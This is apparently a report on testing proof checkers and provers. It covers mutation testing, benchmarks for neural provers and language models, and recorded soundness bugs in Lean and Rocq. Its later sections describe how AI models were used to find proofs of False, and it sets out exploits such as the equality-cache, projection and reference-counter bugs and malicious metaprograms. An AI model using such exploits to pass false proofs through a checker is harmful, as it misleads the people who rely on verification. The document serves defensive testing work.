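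The trick is consistent with the rule about known-good tests, because the false acceptance comes from a second, known-bad test. The tester uses the first test only to find which wrong answer to try. The same idea could work for a checker of lambda terms. If the checker rejects K as a proof of A → (B → A) and reports that K has the type A → (B → B), the tester can submit K as a proof of the second formula.

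This works only if the bug also makes the checker reject something correct. In BCF's unchecked steps, the checker accepts true and false equations alike, so there is no false rejection to convert.

### Where the known-bad inputs came from

The experiments on solvers and checkers differ most in how the testers knew that an answer was wrong.

| Study | Source of the test inputs | How testers identified a wrong answer | Soundness bugs found |
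|---|---|---|---|
| Winterer and colleagues | Pairs of formulas fused into one | The construction fixes the answer | 29 |
| Sun and colleagues | Old formulas with new parts | Two solvers disagree, and the values from one settle the matter | 4 |
| Cai and colleagues | Valid certificates with random changes | A checker proved sound rejects a step | 3 unsound rules, 2 of them already known |
| Pardalos and colleagues | Random programs, then the checker's own wrong results | Running the program gives the right result | 9 |

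Testers who construct the answer in advance need no second solver, but they can test only formulas they know how to build. Comparing two tools works on any input both can read, but it misses errors they share. It can also reveal mistakes in the tests themselves. Donaldson describes how researchers tested Frama-C, which analyses C programs, with random programs from a generator called Csmith. They found fifty bugs in Frama-C, and Frama-C revealed that some of Csmith's programs broke the rules of C, which Csmith's designers had meant to prevent.

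Mutated proofs resemble real ones, so they often pass a checker's first tests and reach the rules that matter. But the tester still needs to know which of them are invalid. The principal type determines this for simply typed lambda terms. For BCF's certificates, Cai and colleagues relied on Keel to identify which steps to examine.

Testers of a proof assistant's kernel may not have a checker proved sound for the same logic. They can still mutate proofs and compare the kernel with an independent checker, but when the two disagree, either could be wrong.

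## Experiments on neural provers and language models

The generators used to test provers can also produce the many examples needed to train a neural network, far more than people have written by hand. They can then produce new formulas to test the network on, and a type checker can verify every proof the network returns.

### Filling in a proof one rule at a time

In *Automated proof synthesis for propositional logic with deep neural networks*, Sekiyama and Suenaga (2018) trained a network to build lambda terms step by step. Their logic has implication, "and" and "or", which gives eight inference rules. A partial proof is a term with holes. For A → (B → A), the search starts with a single hole of that type. The function rule turns it into λx.[ ], whose hole has type B → A, and then into λx.λy.[ ], whose hole has type A. The variable rule fills the last hole with x.

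At each hole, the network estimates how likely each rule is to be right, given the whole formula, the position of the hole and the formula to be proved there. The search program multiplies these estimates to score each partial proof. It extends the highest-scoring partial proof and discards any that fail the type check. If the network ranks the right rule second at some step, the search can still try that rule later.

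For training data, Sekiyama and Suenaga generated all small normal-form proofs and added larger random ones, 167,744 in total, each with its principal type. They broke these proofs into about 1.9 million steps and held out about a tenth of the steps for testing. They seem to have held out whole proofs, which would make the test fair, because the held-out set contains 16,774 first steps, a tenth of the number of proofs to the nearest whole number, while its total number of steps is slightly more than a tenth. However, the paper describes a split of individual steps, which would have left most of almost every test proof in the training data.

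The network chose the right rule for 96.79% of the held-out steps. It did worse on the application rule, which makes up only 1.7% of the training steps. It recognised 78% of the places that needed this rule, and its accuracy fell from 94% near the start of a proof to 35% at the eighth level. If each choice were right 96.79% of the time, independently of the others, the network would get a 30-step proof right at the first attempt only 38% of the time.

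The search makes up for many of these errors. With three minutes per formula, the system proved all 500 test formulas with small proofs and 466 of 500 with larger proofs. An earlier system by Sekiyama and others, which used a network's guess at the whole proof as a guide, proved only 157 of those with larger proofs. Sekiyama and Suenaga do not claim to beat ordinary provers. Their search never ends on an unprovable formula, so it cannot replace a decision procedure.

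### Translating formulas into proofs

Tarau's paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Logic and Practice of Programming (LPOP)* treats proving as translation. He used an LSTM, a type of network that reads and writes sequences and was then common in machine translation. Formulas and proofs both become short strings. In a formula, 0 stands for an arrow and comes before its two parts. In a proof, 1 stands for λ and 0 for application. The formula A → (A → B) → B and its proof λx.λy.y x become

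0A00ABB:1A1B0BA,

where the letters after the colon are the proof's variables, renamed A and B. The network reads the part before the colon and has to write the part after it.

The network succeeded on 100 out of 100 linear logic formulas and 92 out of 100 intuitionistic logic formulas that it had not seen in training. These samples are small, so the failure rate in linear logic could still be as high as 3% (by the rule of three), and the success rate in intuitionistic logic could be from about 85% to 96%.

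Tarau explains the perfect score by the unusually close match between linear proofs and their principal types. A proof's tree can be reversibly rearranged into the tree of its type. A network that has learned this rearrangement doesn't need to search, so the result is weak evidence that it could prove theorems requiring a search. In intuitionistic logic a formula may have several proofs, so a tester has to check the type of the network's answer instead of comparing the answer with the stored proof.

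Tarau suggests that a trained network could replace the symbolic prover. Such a network would be safe to use if a type checker checked its proofs, but it would miss theorems that a prover of a dozen lines finds. Tarau also trained a network on a mixture of theorems and unprovable formulas, with a question mark as the correct output for the unprovable ones. He gives its accuracy only as a graph, which doesn't separate theorems marked with a question mark from unprovable formulas that received a supposed proof. The type checker would catch all of these false proofs but wouldn't detect the missed theorems.

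### Learning from dead ends

An, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learn from Failure*, trained a language model, Llama-2-7B, on intuitionistic theorems with proofs in Lean. They started from formulas instead of lambda terms, numbering all formulas over a limited set of atoms and drawing numbers at random. A conventional search program then looked for proofs, using a shortcut that made it miss about one theorem in a thousand.

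The search program recorded the steps that failed as well as those that worked. To prove A → (A or B), for instance, it might assume A, try to prove B, get stuck, go back, and prove A instead. An and colleagues trained a model called TrialMaster on the whole record, including the instructions to go back, whereas an ordinary training set would contain only the steps that worked.

After training on 109,887 theorems with relatively short proofs, the model proved all 1,000 test theorems with proofs of similar length and 88.7% of another 1,000 with longer proofs. A second model, trained only on successful steps, proved 59.3% of the theorems with longer proofs.

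That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the second model could not backtrack and a single Lean error ended its attempt. A model trained on successful steps proved up to 88.4% when An and colleagues added a separate program to do the backtracking. This setup called Lean 72% more often than TrialMaster did, so the main benefit of learning from failures was efficiency. Training on dead ends helped only up to a point, as a version trained on longer records of failed attempts proved 72.4%.

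### Scores for newer language models

A search for results from 2025 and 2026 found no scores for language models on formulas generated from typed lambda terms, or on finding a term of a given type. The closest benchmarks test related skills, and most of their scores come from old models.

*Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests models in the opposite direction, from a program to its type. Its benchmark, TF-Bench, has 188 functions from Haskell's standard library. Each problem gives the model a function's code and the types of everything the function calls, and the model has to give the function's type. A second version replaces all meaningful names with labels such as f1 and T1, which makes no difference to a type inference algorithm.

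The models scored much lower without the original names. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 90.42% with the names and 55.85% without them, and the latter was the best result without names among 64 models. The original functions are older than any of the models and are probably in their training data, so some of the higher score may come from memory. Reasoning before answering helped most when the names were removed. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 30% to 51% without the names, but only from 78% to 84% with them.

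He and colleagues compare the model's answer with the type that the library declares, which can mark a correct answer wrong because a declared type can be narrower than the principal type. They say that each function has only one correct type, but Haskell defines asTypeOf as the K combinator and declares its type as A → A → A to force both arguments to have the same type. A model that correctly inferred A → B → A for a function like this would get no credit.

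LamBench, by the programmer Victor Taelin, tests how well models write programs in a bare lambda calculus called Lamb. Its 120 problems range from adding numbers to writing a Sudoku solver. According to AI Beat (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 did best in April 2026, each solving 108. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 87, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 solved none.

AI Beat takes the jump from 0 to 87 as a sign that a new ability appeared with one generation of models. But a score of exactly zero, even on addition, could also mean that the older models' answers were in the wrong format or that the test software failed. The ranking also depended on how Taelin ran the models. A commenter on Hacker News reports that GPT-5.5, which had solved 89 problems, moved to the top when Taelin ran it again through OpenAI's API.

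Lamb has no types, so its programs aren't proofs. LamBench checks them by running them on a few inputs, and a program that passes can still be wrong on others. High scores do show that the models of early 2026 could write and manipulate lambda terms fairly well, so the best of them could probably prove the type of a small random term easily.

Two other benchmarks from early 2025 used generated logic problems, but in classical logics. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* presents ProverQA, a set of 1,500 questions at three levels of difficulty. Leading models got barely more than half of the hardest questions right. *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* tests models on writing formal Boolean logic proofs, which a program can check, and reports that Llama models learned to write them well from synthetic examples.

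### A proof or just an answer

If a model returns lambda terms, the type checker rejects the wrong ones, so a test suite of only theorems is enough to measure the model's ability. The model can't pass by giving the same answer every time, because no single term proves every formula.

A model that only answers "provable" or "not provable" can reject a theorem or accept a formula that isn't one, and a suite of theorems can detect only the first mistake. The table shows how a model would score if it gave the same answer every time.

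| Test suite | Always "provable" | Always "not provable" |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems only | 100% | 0% |
| Half theorems, half unprovable formulas | 50% | 50% |
| All formulas with seven arrows | 22% | 78% |
| Lescanne's 20,000 random formulas | At most 3.8% | At least 96.2% |

Adding unprovable formulas is therefore necessary, but the mixture matters. On Lescanne's sample, a model with no logical ability could score 96%. A program that answered "provable" only when one of his quick checks succeeded would be wrong about at most 26 of the 20,000 formulas, scoring at least 99.87% without a real proof search.

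On a balanced suite, a model gains nothing by always giving the same answer, but its score doesn't measure how reliable its answers would be on other mixtures of formulas. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of theorems and 90% of unprovable formulas. With the same error rates on all formulas with seven arrows, 28% of its "provable" answers would be wrong, because most of those formulas are unprovable. On random formulas like Lescanne's, about 74% would be wrong. Testers should therefore report false acceptances and false rejections separately.

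The theorems and the unprovable formulas also have to look alike. If the theorems are principal types of linear lambda terms, every atom in them occurs exactly twice, and a model could recognise them by counting how often each atom occurs. To avoid this, the tester can make each unprovable formula by replacing one occurrence of an atom in a theorem. For example, A → (A → B) → B becomes C → (A → B) → B, which is false when C is true and A and B are false. Some changed formulas are still theorems, so the tester should keep only those that are false in at least one row of their truth table.

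Requiring a lambda term or a Kripke countermodel with every answer is better still. Checking the term or countermodel would catch both kinds of wrong answer, so the model's only failures would be formulas it couldn't settle.

### Fresh questions, many of them easy

The drop in TF-Bench scores after renaming illustrates why generated questions are useful. Any fixed set of questions can end up in a model's training data, but a generator can produce new ones for every test. A commenter on Hacker News proposed doing this with random lambda terms, provided the model has no access to tools. A model that can run code could write a prover like Tarau's lprove and use it to answer every question, so the test would measure whether the model knows Dyckhoff's rules rather than whether it can find proofs itself.

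Generated suites can also be large enough to separate models with similar scores. Another commenter calculated that reliably distinguishing a model that solves 50% of problems from one that solves 51% takes about 39,000 attempts per model. A generator can provide a different formula for each attempt, while repeating LamBench's 120 problems that many times would measure only how well the models do on those problems.

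Generating many theorems is easier than controlling their difficulty, because so many of them are trivial. Making formulas larger doesn't reliably make them harder to prove. All the theorems in the experiments by An and colleagues had 16 connectives, yet TrialMaster proved every test theorem with a short proof and missed more than a tenth of those with long ones. A useful test suite would group its theorems by the length of their shortest known proofs, or by how long a conventional prover takes on them, and report a score for each group.

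Even the hardest of these formulas differ greatly from ordinary mathematics. They have no numbers, definitions or induction, and a prover never has to find a useful lemma in a large library. Training on generated logic transfers to some extent, since a small Llama model trained on questions like ProverQA's also improved on other sets of logic questions. But An and colleagues did not test TrialMaster on general mathematics, so their results don't show whether learning from dead ends helps there.

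ProofBench, a benchmark run by Vals AI, tests mathematics more directly by asking models for Lean proofs of graduate-level problems. Epoch AI explains that a proof either passes the Lean checker or fails, with no partial credit and no human or AI judge. Generated lambda terms are scored the same way, but with a far simpler checker. If a model got a false proof past the Lean checker, the benchmark would count it as a success.

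## The record of deployed proof checkers and their public test suites

How easily a model could get a false proof past a checker depends partly on how many errors remain in the checkers in everyday use. Mathematicians and engineers have used Isabelle, Rocq and Lean for years, and some of the soundness bugs they found are on record. Since January 2026, developers of Lean checkers have also had a public test suite, in which about a third of the tests are proofs that a checker must reject.

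### One bug a decade, or one a year

In January 2026 Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle in the 1980s, estimated that it has had about one soundness error a decade. The usual figure for Rocq is about one critical bug a year. Lean 3 had a better record than either, since according to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4 kept Lean 3's C++ kernel, but its developers added fast arithmetic and other features, which introduced some soundness bugs.

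Some of the bugs were in arithmetic. Lean defines operations on natural numbers step by step, starting from 0. Calculating that way is too slow for large numbers, so the kernel runs ordinary compiled code instead, which has to agree with the definitions in every case. In January 2021 the two gave different remainders for 1 divided by 0. The remainder is 1 by Lean's definition, and Lean has a theorem to that effect, but the compiled code returned 0. The kernel therefore accepted a calculation showing that the remainder was 0, which together with the theorem gave 1 = 0. The proof of False fitted on one line, and Lean reported that it used no axioms.

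In 2022 a bug in calculations with very large numbers again made the Lean kernel accept a false proof, although an independent checker rejected it. Comparing the compiled code with the definitions for all numbers up to ten would have found the 2021 bug, but not one that affects only huge numbers. Lean has since set a default limit of 128 megabytes on the size of any number in the kernel, according to its release notes, partly to keep calculations within the range where its arithmetic library has had plenty of use.

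These bugs did little visible harm at the time. *Talk on Formal Verification* (Carneiro, 2016) quotes Paulson as saying that, as far as he knew, nobody had published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. Ten years later, Lean and an independent checker both accepted a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

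Rocq's developers keep an unusually detailed list of critical bugs, *critical-bugs.md*. The edition released with version 8.20, when the system was still called Coq, has 49 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones. The list goes back to version 8.0, released in 2004, so the rate is between two and three bugs a year, higher than the usual figure.

Many of these bugs affect only some users. Of the 49 fixed bugs, 19 were in the parts of Rocq that carry out computations inside proofs, mostly in optional components built for speed. Sixteen of the 19 did not affect coqchk, a separate checker that leaves those components out, so users who recheck their proofs with coqchk are protected from those 16.

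Developers also disagree about what counts as a soundness bug. Around 2016, Isabelle users learned that a devious user could sneak in a circular definition and prove 1 = 0 from it. In a message quoted in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics* (2018), Paulson wrote that he did not consider this a soundness bug, because users should take responsibility for their definitions. Rocq's list includes bugs that a user can trigger only with a specially written plugin or a doctored file, so it would probably have included the circular definition too. The distinction matters little if an AI system writes the definitions as well as the proofs.

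The counts also depend on who looks for bugs. The list credits one developer, Gaëtan Gilbert, with finding or helping to find 13 of the 55 bugs. If he had worked on Isabelle instead, the two records might be more similar. No one knows how many proofs each system has checked, or how unusual those proofs were.

Most of the list's risk ratings describe how likely a bug is to be triggered by accident, such as "unlikely to be activated by chance" or "unrealistic to be exploited by chance". One unfixed bug in coqchk is rated "none" because it requires a crafted file. These ratings don't apply to a system that searches for anything the checker will accept.

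One recorded bug closely resembles the flaw in the imaginary checker with a 256-row table. If a user defined a datatype with more than 256 constructors (the basic ways of building its values), one of Rocq's fast components could confuse two of the constructors. Version 8.1 introduced the bug, which remained for about eight years, until March 2015. Hardly anyone writes a datatype that large, so ordinary use was unlikely to reveal it.

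Valid proofs helped expose some soundness bugs. Enrico Tassi found one by running coqchk on a large mathematical library that Rocq had already accepted. Rocq had failed to store some of the constraints that keep its types consistent. Pierre-Marie Pédrot found another while investigating why the kernel was failing to recognise equal terms. Besides making Rocq unsound, each bug had a symptom that users could notice without trying to exploit it.

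### How the Lean Kernel Arena works

Joachim Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026. It runs many Lean checkers on the same tests and publishes the results.

A checker's input is a finished proof exported from Lean as a text file. The file contains the theorem, its proof and every definition they depend on (Breitner et al., 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*). Each part of an expression has its own numbered entry, and larger expressions refer to smaller ones by number. Even the file for n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1 has 572 lines. The checker accepts the file, rejects it or declines to judge it.

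This format leaves out many ways to cheat, such as stating a theorem that doesn't mean what its readers think, or using a malicious program to change files on the user's computer. One user suggested adding such attacks, but Breitner preferred to keep the arena as a "nice safe walled garden" that tests only whether a proof is good or bad.

In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena had 36 checkers and 277 tests:

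- 97 invalid proofs, which a checker should reject
- 150 valid proofs, which it should accept
- 30 corner cases, for which either answer is acceptable

The ranking sorts checkers first by soundness, measured by the number of invalid proofs they accept, and then by the number of valid proofs they reject. Ties go to the checker that takes less time on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Declining a test counts as neither right nor wrong, so a checker that declines everything would rank above one that accepts a single invalid proof.

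Crashes count as declined tests, which is a little generous to the checkers. A crash can mean that an input has corrupted the checker's memory, and an attacker may be able to exploit that to make the checker accept an invalid proof. Rocq's list includes an unfixed bug of this kind.

The corner cases exist because Lean has no complete specification apart from the official kernel. Early on, the independent checker nanoda accepted "theorems" whose types were not propositions. Nobody can prove False this way, but the official kernel rejects such files, and Breitner wanted the checkers to agree. Nanoda's developer, Chris Bailey, added the missing check within an hour. The arena listed two other tests, etaRuleK and etaCtor, as invalid in June 2026, but they seem to have become corner cases by November.

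In Lean's official kernel, unlike in the simply typed lambda calculus, computation doesn't always preserve a term's type. In one pair of corner cases, the kernel accepts an expression but rejects what appears to be the same expression after a computation step.

### Checkers that accept Mathlib and invalid proofs

Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof. Three of the nine also accept all of Mathlib, a 5.9-gigabyte file. The table compares them with four checkers that accept no invalid proofs. The arena calculates the table's processor times from the number of instructions each checker runs.

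| Checker | Invalid proofs accepted, out of 97 | Valid proofs accepted, out of 150 | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 0 | 150 | 33.7 minutes |
| nano-lean | 0 | 150 | 63 seconds |
| nanoda | 0 | 148 | 16 minutes |
| lean4lean | 0 | 143 | 40.3 minutes |
| tenet-jvm | 1 | 149 | 21 minutes |
| nanoclo | 2 | 149 | 8.4 minutes |
| rpylean | 4 | 148 | 96 seconds |

Rpylean accepts 148 of the 150 valid proofs, including Mathlib, at about 20 times the official kernel's speed, and fails to finish the other two. It also accepts four invalid proofs, whereas lean4lean accepts none. A test suite with only valid proofs would miss this difference and make rpylean look more reliable, because lean4lean wrongly rejects seven valid proofs and rpylean rejects none.

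The single false acceptance by tenet-jvm involves a pair of tests about logarithms of whole numbers. The checker rejects the valid proof and accepts the invalid one. Pardalos and colleagues exploited the same pattern in equivalence checkers, where a false rejection often led them to a false acceptance. Tenet-jvm's error doesn't affect anything in Mathlib, so checking even an enormous library can miss a bug that a single valid proof reveals.

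The nine checkers make 29 false acceptances in total. Only one is on a test from the tutorial for people writing a new checker, which supplies 47 of the 97 invalid tests. Developers build their checkers by working through the tutorial, so they fix these errors along the way. Six of the nine checkers accept the same invalid proof, a test called rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested, although some of the six appear to be versions of the same program.

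### Where invalid proofs come from

Before the arena, checker developers had few invalid proofs to test with. Hill (March 2025) asked in *Negative lean kernel tests* whether any existed, and Bailey offered those he had written for nanoda. Julian Berman, who was writing the checker rpylean with Hill, tried them on a version with all the functions that check declarations deliberately switched off, and it failed only two tests. Bailey pointed out that some of his tests depended on nanoda's settings and on a modified exporter, so they may have been less demanding for rpylean than he intended.

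Valid proofs are easy to get by exporting a library, but invalid ones are harder because Lean normally blocks them and a realistic file is too long to write by hand. Bailey suggested making small changes to an exported valid proof, or using Lean's features for bypassing its own checks. He also listed errors worth testing, such as references to definitions that don't exist and two declarations with the same name.

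Many tutorial tests follow this approach, with one small file for each rule that a checker might omit. Other tests reproduce errors in particular checkers. Breitner promised a drink to anyone who found a hole in a simple kernel he had written, because each hole would reveal a missing test.

The test nat-rec-rules comes from a mistake in the checker nanoda, according to Lean Kernel Arena's June 2026 page *Checker "always-decline"*. A file that defines the natural numbers also contains rules for computing functions on them. These rules state what a function returns at 0 and how to get its value at n + 1 from its value at n. A checker should work out the correct rules itself and compare them with those in the file. Nanoda accidentally compared the file's rules with themselves, so any rules would pass.

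The test supplies a false rule under which every function keeps the value it has at 0. Since x + 0 = x, this rule makes x + (y + 1) equal to x, so 1 + 1 = 1. But for specific numbers, nanoda used its built-in arithmetic, which correctly gives 1 + 1 = 2. Together, these results make 1 equal to 2. Nanoda accepted a proof of False built on this kind of conflict until Bailey fixed the comparison.

A second test, constlevels, comes from a bug in the official kernel. Lean sorts its types into numbered levels, called universes, to avoid the contradiction that a type of all types would cause. Some definitions work at several levels, so an expression that uses one has to include the levels at which to use it. When the kernel compared two expressions, it sometimes replaced a name with its definition without checking that the replacement had worked. If the expression had the wrong number of levels,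 the replacement failed and the kernel corrupted its own memory.

An expression with the wrong number of levels was also on Bailey's list of March 2025. The list did not point to the bug in the official kernel, but a developer who had tried such expressions in enough places might have found it. This fits Carneiro's explanation of why ordinary tests miss soundness bugs. Such bugs tend to occur where the developer "did not even consider the error condition", so nobody writes a test for it. Bailey wrote his list for rpylean's developers, but rpylean still accepts an invalid proof called const-level-arity, which seems to contain the same kind of error.

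The arena also includes deliberate attacks. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* describes one that originally relied on two different expressions having the same hash, a short code that a program uses to compare long expressions quickly. This collision caused some kernels to accept an ordinary type as a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the attacker could make "true" and "false" equal and derive a contradiction.

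### What old bugs say about the next one

The arena's maintainers ask for new tests, "in particular tests that should be rejected". A new invalid proof might expose an error in any of the 36 checkers, whereas another valid library would mostly repeat what Mathlib already covers and could not directly show that a checker accepts invalid proofs.

In June 2026 the collection had 49 invalid tests, seven of them outside the tutorial. By late November it had 97, including 50 outside the tutorial. Part of the increase followed the first large AI searches for kernel bugs.

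The official kernel rejects all 97, but we can't infer from this how likely it is to reject the next invalid proof, because the tests are far from a random sample of future attacks. If they were a random sample, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate. Lean's developers fix a bug when they learn of it, so an old exploit against the official kernel becomes a test that the kernel passes. The same applies to nanoda, which once accepted at least two of these proofs and now makes no errors on the tests.

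None of the arena's tests in June 2026 covered a bug in how the official Lean kernel handled certain nested datatypes. The bug let a malicious program prove False or any other theorem, so a checker could have passed every test and still accepted a proof of False. Lean (2026) announced a fix on 28 July, and the arena now has a test, nested-unused-param, that appears to reproduce the bug.

Tests based on old bugs are more informative for checkers whose developers have not yet adjusted them to the tests. The best evidence would be each checker's result on a new invalid proof that its developer had not yet seen. The arena keeps the results of earlier rounds, so someone could work out some of these first results if they accounted for changes in the tests and in Lean itself. These results would still measure only resistance to the kinds of bugs that people had already thought of.

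The old tests are still useful because developers repeat one another's mistakes and can reintroduce their own. They are least informative about new features. The bugs that Carneiro describes in Lean 4 came with new code, for which no earlier exploit could exist.

### What generated lambda terms would add

Mathlib already contains huge numbers of functions and applications, so valid pairs of lambda terms and types would add little as tests. A checker that mixed up variables in ordinary proofs would almost certainly reject something in Mathlib.

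Invalid pairs would be more useful. Changing one atom in the principal type of λx.λy.x y, for instance, gives

(A → B) → C → B.

In the term, x is a function from A to B, but its argument y now has type C. A faulty checker might accept the proof because x returns a B, without comparing A with C. That checker would also accept every valid proof in Mathlib, because the comparison it skips would succeed in all of them. The formula is false when C is true and A and B are false, so accepting this proof in Lean would make it possible to prove False.

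This mistake is realistic. One of the arena's tests, proj-of-prop, catches checkers that skip the same comparison in one place. The test defines a container that should hold a proof of False, puts a proof of True in it, and takes that proof out again. A checker that doesn't examine the proof when it is put in will treat it as a proof of False when it is taken out.

Generated pairs would also be easy to turn into test files because they need only a few propositions as variables, without most of the surrounding definitions that make invalid Lean files hard to write.

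A few generated pairs would probably find most of the bugs that these tests can find. The tutorial's second test, a definition with mismatched types, is enough to catch a checker that never compares types. Millions of pairs would help only if a checker skips the comparison in rare situations, such as when it reuses a stored result or takes a shortcut for speed. Nano-lean checks Mathlib 32 times as fast as the official kernel, and programs that fast usually contain many shortcuts, so these tests may be worth running on it.

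Testing with formulas generated from typed lambda terms would probably not have caught any of the 29 false acceptances in the current table. Judging by the names of the tests, those errors involve datatypes, universe levels, built-in numbers and other features that formulas made of atoms and arrows cannot express.

Changing exported proofs, as Bailey suggested, could test these features. A program could alter random entries in small pieces of Mathlib, as Cai and colleagues did with certificates, and run all 36 checkers on the results. Some altered proofs would still be valid, so a person would have to examine each disagreement to find out which checkers were wrong. An invalid proof that every checker accepted would go unnoticed, and that is more likely when checkers share code or ideas. For example, according to the arena's page on lean4lean, that checker probably shares some bugs with the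 official kernel because its author based it on the official code.

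## AI systems set to break proof checkers

A language model can search for invalid proofs that a checker accepts by reading the checker's source code, identifying a possible missing check, writing a file that exploits the gap, and running the checker on it. The search needs no reference prover, because any accepted proof of False that adds no axioms reveals an error in the checker or its logic. In 2026 several people gave models this task.

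### Rocq in March, Lean in July

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 try to prove False in Rocq and in three Lean checkers. With about 72 hours of compute and hints from experts, it found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Rocq's list of critical bugs grew by two or three a year over two decades, so if the seven proofs exploit seven different bugs, the model found roughly as many as people used to find in two or three years.

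These numbers are not a ranking of the systems, because the hints were unequal. A hint about which part of a kernel to examine can save most of the search. The zero for Lean's official kernel is weak evidence that the kernel had no bugs, since the result depends on the model, the hints and the budget.

By July, Patrick Hulin had used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find a soundness bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of False or any other theorem, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The bug was in the code for opaque declarations, which are definitions whose content Lean hides from later proofs. That content must not include a free variable, which is a variable that no λ or other binder introduces. The kernel checked for free variables in ordinary definitions and theorems but not in opaque declarations. A free variable stands for an undischarged assumption,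 so a proof containing one may depend on something that nobody has proved.

To exploit the bug, an attacker needs a malicious metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean while it processes the file. Lean's developers point out that such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. For proofs that may have been written to deceive, they recommend the tool comparator. It exports the finished proof as plain data and checks that data separately, where the metaprogram cannot interfere, so Hulin's bug did not affect comparator.

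### OpenAI's two rounds

At the end of July, while Lean's developers were dealing with a bug in nested datatypes, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, lists six repairs resulting from this search in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of these as fixes for soundness bugs, one as a fix for a possible soundness bug and two as neither.

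One of the three soundness bugs was in the module system. Another let users choose names that clashed with those the kernel creates internally when it processes nested datatypes. The third was that the kernel didn't recognise that some universe level expressions may turn out to mean Prop, the universe of propositions, which has special rules. Only the third bug could get a false proof past comparator. Nanoda caught all the mistakes from this round.

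Selsam then reported three more ways to prove False, which OpenAI's internal models had found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) described them in September, after the developers had released fixes on 21 August. All three need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but hardly at all for people checking their own work.

- **The equality cache.** The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal, and it stored the successful answers by putting equal expressions into groups. If it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it would then report that a equals c. But its direct test misses some true equalities, so without the first two questions it might have answered no. A crafted input used this dependence on order to build a recursor, the function Lean generates for defining things by recursion on a datatype, whose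 type and computation rule disagreed.
- **Projections.** A projection takes one component out of a structure, such as the first item of a pair. Lean restricts projections from proofs, because proofs that it treats as equal must not yield different data. When the kernel couldn't work out whether a type was a proposition, it answered no and skipped the restriction.
- **The reference counter.** Lean's runtime counts how many references point to each object, so that it can free the memory when none remain. The counter had 32 bits and could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the kernel use memory that it had already freed, and extend this to a proof of False.

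Another checker, nanoda, rejected both of the different exploits that OpenAI's agent produced from the equality cache. It accepted the false proof based on projections, but Lean's developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, would not have. The counter bug did not affect nanoda because nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime.

### Other faults reported in 2026

Security advisories from the same year describe more faults in Rocq, some of which may have made Stérin's seven proofs possible. Three concern the guard checker, the part of Rocq that checks that recursive functions finish. A function that calls itself forever can be declared to return a proof of False even though it never returns anything, so Rocq has to reject it.

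VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* credits one of these faults to Stérin and Jonathan Brossard. When several functions called one another, the guard checker examined only the calls each function made to itself, so it missed arguments that grew in calls between functions. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* credits the same two people with a second fault, which let a recursive function escape the check by passing itself to another recursive function. Version 9.2.0 fixed both but still had the third fault, which OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describes. After a rewrite changes a datatype, the guard checker still uses its old record of how the datatype's parts nest.

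Two other Rocq faults involve modules, the units into which users divide their files. A user can switch off the check on universe levels inside a module, and Rocq should switch it back on when the module ends. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, Rocq restored the setting it displays to users, but the kernel's copy stayed off. A user could then prove False without axioms while Rocq reported the check as active. In the other case, when Rocq copies a definition out of a module, it loses the record that the definition's author had switched the check off. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* explains that the command for listing a theorem's assumptions then omits this. Coqchk does reject the file.

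AI tools also found errors in the code around kernels. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a mismatch that the security firm found while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. When a program reads one byte of a text at an astronomically large position, Lean's definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The firm used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's kernel was not at fault. The proof relied on compiled code, so it depended on an extra axiom, which appears when the theorem's axioms are listed.

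### What simply typed terms would have reached

The table shows how close Lean's and Rocq's developers would have come to finding each fault if they had tested their checkers with every typed lambda term that Tarau's programs can generate, along with near misses made by changing an atom in each formula. It leaves out the repair of what Lean's developers call only a possible soundness issue.

| Fault | What the input has to contain | Reach of simply typed terms |
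|---|---|---|
| Lean: free variables | An opaque declaration | Code never run |
| Lean: module system | Modules | Code never run |
| Lean: universe levels | A level that may or may not mean Prop | Probably code never run |
| Lean: name clash | Nested datatypes | Code never run |
| Lean: equality cache | Equal expressions that the direct test cannot match | Code run, but never in the failing state |
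| Lean: projections | A structure whose type the kernel cannot classify | Code never run |
| Lean: reference counter | Billions of references to one object | Reached only at extreme size |
| Lean: text slicing, outside the kernel | Compiled code and a huge position | Code never run |
| Rocq: guard checker, three faults | Recursive functions | Code never run |
| Rocq: universe check left off | A module that changes a setting | Code never run |
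| Rocq: lost record of the setting | A module whose content Rocq copies | Code never run |

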